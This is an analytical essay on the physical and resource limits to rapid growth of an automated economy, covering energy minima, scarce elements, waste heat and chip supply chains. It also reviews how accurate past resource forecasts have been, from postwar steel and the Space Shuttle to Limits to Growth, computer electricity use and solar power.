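Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy needed to turn ore, oil or air into a given material. Engineers calculate it from the Gibbs free energy, which measures the least work a chemical change requires. For most materials, the minimum is between a few MJ and a few tens of MJ per kilogram:

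| Material | Energy used today (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Carbon steel | 13 | 7 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Silicon switches | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero |

Copper's minimum energy requirement is below zero because its usual ore contains sulphur, which releases energy as it reacts with oxygen. In practice, miners dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and that uses far more energy than the chemistry.

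The figures for today's energy use include the fuel burnt to generate electricity, so they make industry look less efficient than it is. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum energy that physics allows, and decades of work have barely improved on that. Better chemistry could therefore make growth only a few times faster. If making every material took only the minimum energy, the payback time in the main case would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4, and the doubling time, counting delays but not factories, would be just under four days.

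This minimum is per kilogram of material, and engineers can try to use less material. Most of the improvement over today's solar power comes from making the equipment lighter.

### Which elements run out first

Binder compared the elements his system needs with the world's reserves, the deposits that companies could profitably mine today. Caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite, would run out first. His figures imply that caesium reserves could supply a system of about 60 terawatts (TW, a trillion watts) and iodine reserves one of about 70 TW. The world now uses about 18 TW, so both limits are less than two doublings away.

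Mine output would fall short long before the reserves ran out. *The Resource Demand of Terawatt-Scale Perovskite Tandem Photovoltaics* (Wagner, Suo and colleagues, 2023) calculated that making 1 TW of rated capacity a year would take 11 times the world's annual caesium output and over a third of its annual iodine output. Binder's system needs about 150 TW of rated capacity to deliver a steady 18 TW, because panels rarely reach their rated power and batteries lose some energy. That would take 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, or about 55 years of world output, and about 1,700 years of caesium output. USGS's *Iodine* (2026) mentions only one large expansion in Chile, the leading producer, of 4,000 tons a year.

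These limits apply to one recipe, which chemists can change. Wagner and colleagues conclude that manufacturers must replace caesium, and the two organic compounds that could take its place come from very common chemicals. Tuck (2026) reports in *Cesium* that many people who used caesium for other purposes have already switched to other minerals because it is so hard to obtain. Iodine is harder to replace, but seawater contains a great deal of it, though extracting it costs more. Binder's design already avoids indium, a scarce metal in the transparent electrodes of many solar cells.

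Copper would last much longer than caesium. Binder's figures suggest that copper reserves would run out at about 1,100 TW, when panels covered almost a fifth of the world's land, and all known and likely deposits at about 1,700 TW. He writes that copper would become a limit only after panels covered most of the land, which is later than these figures imply. With a doubling time of 16 days, the economy would still go from the caesium limit to the copper limit in a little over two months.

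### How large can the economy get before it overheats?

Rapid doubling soon makes an economy enormous. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth has to radiate it away, as in Freitas's grey goo calculation. The physicist Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, estimates the resulting temperature with

T = [(S(1 − α) + p) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

where S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), α is the share that the Earth reflects (0.293), p is human power use divided by the area of the Earth's disc, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The 33 degrees are a simple allowance for greenhouse gases.

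With these figures, the Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* puts world energy use at 20 TW, slightly more than the 18 TW that Murphy and Binder use. Starting from 20 TW, the equation gives:

| Doublings | Energy use (TW) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 0.7°C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 4% | 2.6°C |
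| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 10°C |
| 12 | 81,920 | 67% | 35°C |

After nearly 14 doublings of energy use, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water. Murphy notes that this would take just over 400 years at 2.3% annual growth, roughly the historical rate. An economy that doubled every year would get there in 14 years, and one that doubled every 16 days in about seven months, although the oceans would delay some of the warming. Murphy uses the calculation to show that energy growth has to end, which he thinks may happen within decades. He doesn't expect the Earth to get this hot.

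On current trends, AI alone is a long way from this limit. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that its demand has recently grown at a rate of 0.15 a year, doubling every 4.6 years. At that rate, AI's demand would take nearly 70 years to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight.

Murphy's equation adds human energy use to the heat from sunlight. That is correct for nuclear power and fossil fuels, but a solar panel uses sunlight that the ground might have absorbed anyway. On dark ground, a panel adds very little heat to the planet. It moves some of the heat to wherever people use the electricity. But deserts reflect more light. If the sand reflects 30% of the sunlight and the panel only 10%, each square metre of panel absorbs an average of 40 watts more than the sand would, as much as Binder's film delivers. Solar power from bright deserts would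 then warm the Earth about as much as Murphy's equation predicts.

Land area also limits how far a solar economy can grow. Covering every square metre of land, including farms and cities, with Binder's film would produce about 6,000 TW, just over eight doublings from today. At one doubling every 16 days, reaching that limit would take less than five months. Floating panels could add only a few more doublings.

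80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes waste heat as the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around and predicts that it will push industry into space, where sunlight and minerals are more plentiful. Moving to space would greatly raise the limit on industry's total size, but as with the Dyson swarm, growth would depend on how fast factories there could copy themselves.

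### Could chips and robots keep up?

Binder's calculation covers energy and the materials and factories needed to supply it. He accepts that robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains and might take longer to multiply, and he finds their limits harder to calculate from basic physics.

His table of payback times suggests that this is a serious problem. With the methods of 2017, machine tools take 29 days to pay back, which alone limits growth to 12.6 a year and the doubling time to at least 20 days. That is already longer than the 16 days his solar power system would allow. In the full calculation, today's methods would allow growth of only about 1.5 a year, or a doubling time of five and a half months, even if energy were free. To double every 16 days, the economy would have to grow about ten times as fast, so it would need far more productive ways of making machines as well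 as better solar power.

Binder has replied to the objection about chips in comments posted as djbinder. He argues that chip plants are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that such an economy can make up for long production times by starting more chips in advance. He adds that he hasn't investigated the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.

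Starting early can work in an economy that doubles every year, even if chip plants take two years to build. But if a chip spends three months in production and the economy doubles every 16 days, demand grows about 50-fold in that time, so the factory has to start 50 times as many chips as the economy needs that day. A lithography machine that takes eight months to build would arrive after 15 doublings, when the economy was over 30,000 times larger. Chips made beforehand could support the first few doublings. After that, doubling within weeks would require robots that could build chip plants, and the machines inside them, in weeks.

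### Can we set a limit on unknown technology?

Sixteen days is the shortest doubling time for one design. A better design could be faster, and Binder himself expects AI to transform production within a few doublings. The most important candidate for a faster design is advanced nanotechnology. Forethought argues that smaller machines can build faster, as bacteria do, partly because their greater surface area relative to volume lets them take in materials more quickly.

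Making machines smaller doesn't give them more sunlight, however, so the speed of growth depends on how much material each square metre of collector has to support. If an economy has 10 kilograms of machinery per square metre of panel, and each kilogram takes 40 MJ to make, a panel delivering 40 watts would need 116 days to supply the required 400 MJ. This is true whether the machinery consists of bulldozers or microscopic robots. With only 100 grams per square metre, the panel would need a little over a day. Nanotechnology could therefore speed up growth a great deal by doing the same work with less material, but not just by making the parts smaller.

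Binder also argues that tiny machines would still face physical limits on storing and moving power. Batteries can hold only as much energy as their chemical bonds allow, and a wire needs a certain amount of metal to carry a current, however it was made. If a nanotechnological economy still had to send power across a continent, he expects it would take weeks to double. If it could do everything locally, he can't rule out doubling times of several days.

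Even that isn't a firm minimum. The fastest-growing algae live on sunlight and can double in a few hours, though they produce no electricity and build nothing large. Machines could also burn fuel or use nuclear energy, so sunlight per square metre wouldn't limit them until the fuel ran out. The thermodynamic minimum for turning a given ore into a given material would apply to any technology, but nobody can list all the materials and designs a future technology might use. The calculation gives good reason to think that energy alone would not prevent an economy from doubling in weeks, but it cannot rule out faster doubling.

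## How accurate have earlier resource forecasts been?

Economists and engineers have made calculations like these since the 1940s, and many of the dates they named have passed. Some forecasts came within a few percent, and others were ten times too high or too low. The cases below are famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often resource forecasts fail, but they show which assumptions tend to turn out wrong.

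### Steel after the war

In 1945 many Americans expected the economy to slump once the war ended. Tanks and battleships had taken huge amounts of steel, so many steel mills seemed likely to stand idle. Kohli (2001), in *The Leontief-BLS partnership*, describes how a government office asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to investigate. The Bureau's economists had built an input-output table for 1939 with Wassily Leontief, which showed how much steel went into cars and buildings. They assumed that people would want many more of both after the war, and concluded that even the enlarged wartime steel industry might be too small.

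*Input-Output Economics* (Leontief, 1951) gives an estimate that full employment in 1950 would require at least 98 million tons of steel. Mills made 96.8 million tons that year, about 1% less, but they were running at full capacity, so buyers may have wanted more.

The forecast was accurate partly because production methods changed little. Leontief explains that technology largely determines how much steel a given product needs. But the Bureau also had to be right about what people would buy. Kohli points out that the input-output method alone could not have produced an accurate forecast.

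Barnett (1954), in *Specific Industry Output Projections*, tested a fuller set of projections for 1950 that the Bureau's economists published in 1947. They had worked out one case in which consumers did most of the extra spending and another in which businesses invested heavily, and expected the truth to lie in between. In this selection, 100 stands for an industry's output in 1939:

| Industry | Projected, high consumption | Projected, high investment | Actual, 1950 |
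|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel making | 186 | 229 | 201 |
| Construction | 148 | 251 | 163 |
| Farming and fishing | 167 | 147 | 129 |
| Coal | 174 | 177 | 119 |
| Electricity and manufactured gas | 193 | 183 | 249 |
| Aircraft | 755 | 843 | 614 |

The steel forecast was one of the more accurate ones. The economists had allowed for railways switching from coal to diesel, but they still overestimated the growth of coal about fourfold. Over 28 industries, weighted by size, the average error was 29–30% of 1939 output. A much simpler method, which assumed that each industry would keep its past relationship to the size of the economy, had an average error of 14–22%. Both methods assumed an economy 7–12% larger than the real one, so some of the error did not come from the input-output table. Barnett wanted someone to rerun the table with the actual demand of 1950, which would have been a fairer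 test.

Simple trends can also fail badly. Boschan (1954), in *Productive Capacity, Industrial Production, and Steel Requirements*, fitted a straight line to US steel output and total industrial production between 1919 and 1940. The line fitted well but would have overestimated average steel output in 1947–51 by 31%. In a slump, steel output falls faster than other production, because the industries that use the most steel shrink the most and firms run down their stocks. A line fitted to years that include the Depression therefore exaggerates how much extra steel a growing economy needs.

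Binder cites the 1945 steel estimate to support his own forecasts for an automated economy. The estimate is good evidence that the amount of a basic material in each product can stay stable for several years, but it is weaker evidence about an automated economy, where the mix of industries and their production methods would soon change.

### The Space Shuttle

Gerard O'Neill and others who planned space industry in the 1970s relied on the Space Shuttle, which had not flown yet. NASA expected it to make as many as 60 flights a year, at about $10.5 million each in 1971 dollars. It made 135 flights between 1981 and 2011, fewer than five a year. NASA later put the average cost of a launch at about $450 million, roughly eight times the original figure after inflation. Including development costs, each flight cost about 25 times the original figure.

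The planners had assumed that crews could prepare a returning Shuttle for its next flight in about two weeks. But its engines and thousands of heat-resistant tiles needed so much work that the shortest time between two launches of the same vehicle was 54 days. This work also raised the price of a launch, because NASA had to pay a large permanent workforce however rarely the Shuttle flew. The forecast was partly circular, since low prices depended on frequent flights, which depended on customers attracted by low prices. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the US government stopped using the Shuttle to launch most commercial satellites, which removed many of those customers.

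NASA's original figures work out to about $2,800 per kilogram in today's money. Launches on the cheapest rockets now cost less than that, but prices fell to this level about four decades late. O'Neill took the price and frequency of flights from somebody else's forecast, so his calculations about lunar soil and machine shops could not have revealed the problem.

### The Limits to Growth and the price of metals

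*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues, is one of the most disputed resource forecasts. It used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, industry, food, resources and pollution up to 2100. In the "business as usual" scenario, growth ends in the early 21st century and a shortage of resources then causes a collapse. If the resources are doubled, pollution causes the collapse instead. The authors presented these as scenarios and denied that they were exact predictions.

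The book also listed how long known reserves of various minerals would last. Copper reserves were 308 million tonnes, enough for 36 years at the rate of use at the time. If use kept growing by 4.6% a year, they would run out in 21 years, or around 1993. According to ICSG's *Long Term Availability of Copper*, mines produced 396 million tonnes between 2000 and 2022 alone, and since 1960 the world has on average had 38 years of reserves left.

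Companies have little reason to look for copper they won't sell for 50 years, so the size of reserves depends more on their planning than on how much copper is in the ground. The book allowed for this by repeating the calculation with five times the reserves, which moved the date when copper would run out to about 2020. That date was also wrong, mainly because copper use grew only about half as fast as the book assumed.

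World3 itself has done better. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, report that Graham Turner compared the model with 30 and then 40 years of data and both times found that the business-as-usual scenario matched best. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a later version of the model and found that two other scenarios matched her data best. One assumes twice the resources and ends in collapse, and the other assumes very rapid technological progress and ends in a moderate decline. A scenario in which societies deliberately stop industrial growth matched least well.

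These matches are weaker evidence than they seem. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington notes that for several variables the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020. Earlier data mostly tested whether the model had the growth phase right, which it did, and could not test whether a collapse follows.

Nebel and colleagues adjusted up to 35 of the model's settings to fit recent data. In the adjusted model, a collapse begins between 2024 and 2030, although they warn that the timing is unreliable. One reason for doubt is that the best fit puts 102% of working-age people in the labour force, which is impossible. It also lengthens the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116. They saw a possible sign of the turning point in the UN's Human Development Index, which began to fall in 2019. But the fall coincided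 with the Covid pandemic, and the index had recovered by 2023.

Murphy argued in 2022 that it was too early to call the results invalid, and it still is, because most of the predicted decline lies in the future. He adds that the data already rule out the book's best case, in which growth stops in time. Economists have long objected that the model gives too little weight to prices, which encourage people to find new deposits or substitutes when something becomes scarce. Copper fits their objection, but pollution fits it less well, because nobody has to pay for most of it unless governments act.

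In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon bet on whether metals would become more expensive by 1990. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them the difference if the total price rose after inflation, and they would pay him if it fell. World population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the metals had lost more than half their value.

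Simon was also lucky with his dates. The bet began after a decade of high commodity prices, and a severe recession followed. In 1985 an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin collapsed. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later applied the bet's terms to other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. A ten-year change in price is therefore poor evidence about scarcity. The growth of copper reserves over 60 years is better evidence for Simon's view.

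### Electricity for computers

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy could be using half within a decade. Lovins (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that the US coal industry made a similar claim for 2020, and that senior officials believed it.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the forecast's starting figure by counting devices and measuring how much power they drew. They concluded that the figure was about eight times too high. All office and network equipment together used about 2% of US electricity. The forecast had assumed rapid growth from the inflated figure.

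Efficiency gains later widened the gap between forecast and actual electricity use. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centres grew more than sixfold, but a study Koomey co-wrote found that their electricity use rose only about 6%. According to Lovins, data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023. He says the false forecasts led companies to build hundreds of unneeded power plants, though electricity market deregulation also encouraged the construction.

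The evidence for the present rise in demand is stronger, because analysts start from the number of AI chips sold. The energy savings of the 2010s will also be hard to repeat. Many of them came from replacing servers that were idle most of the time and from improving wasteful cooling systems, but AI data centres already keep their chips busy and cool them efficiently. AI chips are still becoming more efficient, but computing capacity is growing much faster.

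Lovins objects that the technical efficiency of AI roughly quadruples every year. He wrote in May 2025 that growth in US electricity demand from AI had hardly begun to show. He estimated that AI used an average of 3.3 gigawatts worldwide in 2023. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could draw about nine times as much, and idle chips explain only part of the difference. So far, developers have responded to better efficiency by running far more AI. The forecasts for 2030 depend on developers continuing to do this, so they could be too high even though their starting point is sound.

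### Solar power

Official forecasts of solar power were wrong in the opposite direction. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that total in 2016, so about three and a half doublings took seven years instead of the 21 the IEA had expected. Its later outlooks repeated the error for years, typically projecting that annual installations would level off when in fact they kept rising.

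The forecasters underestimated how fast costs would fall. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, as manufacturers gained experience and built larger factories. Government support contributed a great deal. Germany created a market by guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity, and China supported the manufacturers. The IEA points out that its main scenarios include only policies that governments have adopted or announced. That is a fair defence of the method, but many readers used the scenarios as forecasts.

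Solar power also had a materials shortage that looked serious at the time. In 2008 the purified silicon for panels cost more than $400 a kilogram because there were too few factories making it. High prices led companies to build more, and within two years silicon cost less than $100 a kilogram. Panel makers also learned to cut thinner slices and waste less. They used about 16 grams of silicon per watt in 2004 and use 2 or 3 grams today.

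### What this means for new forecasts

All these forecasts went wrong more because of their assumptions about what people would do than because of their arithmetic. People found more copper, replaced coal with oil and gas, used less silicon, and paid for solar panels before these were competitive. None of this required breaking a law of physics, so a limit that rests only on physics, such as the rate at which the Earth can radiate heat, is much more reliable than one that rests on a price or a particular way of making something. The limit that caesium and iodine reserves place on Binder's solar design is of the less reliable kind, like the limit based on copper reserves in 1972.

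Physics can also help to judge whether efficiency gains will offset the growth in an industry's energy use. Murphy notes that LED lamps are ten times as efficient as old-fashioned bulbs but can only get about three times better before they reach the theoretical limit, and that electric motors already turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion. Steelmaking also has little room to improve. Computing has far more, so a forecast of how much electricity a given amount of computing will need in 20 years deserves much less trust than a similar forecast for steel.

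A forecast of scarcity is most reliable for about as long as it takes to build new supply or redesign the product. For purified silicon, that was about two years. Large gas turbines and chip plants take longer to build, so forecasts that they will be scarce until 2028 are plausible. Forecasts that a shortage of a particular metal will stop growth decades later have a poor record, so such a forecast for 2050 is hard to trust unless it explains why miners and engineers could not respond in the meantime.

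Growth forecasts have been both too high and too low. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but the country had only about 100. Reactors became more expensive, electricity demand grew more slowly than expected, and many people opposed new plants. Solar panels had advantages that reactors and the Shuttle lacked. They are small and identical, factories make them by the million, and their price had already been falling for decades when the IEA made its forecast.

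AI chips resemble solar panels in most of these respects, although only a few companies can make them. Humanoid robots are also small enough to mass-produce, but they don't yet have a long record of falling costs in useful work. Nobody has built a factory that copies itself, so any estimate of its cost or copying time is more like NASA's projections for the Shuttle before it flew.
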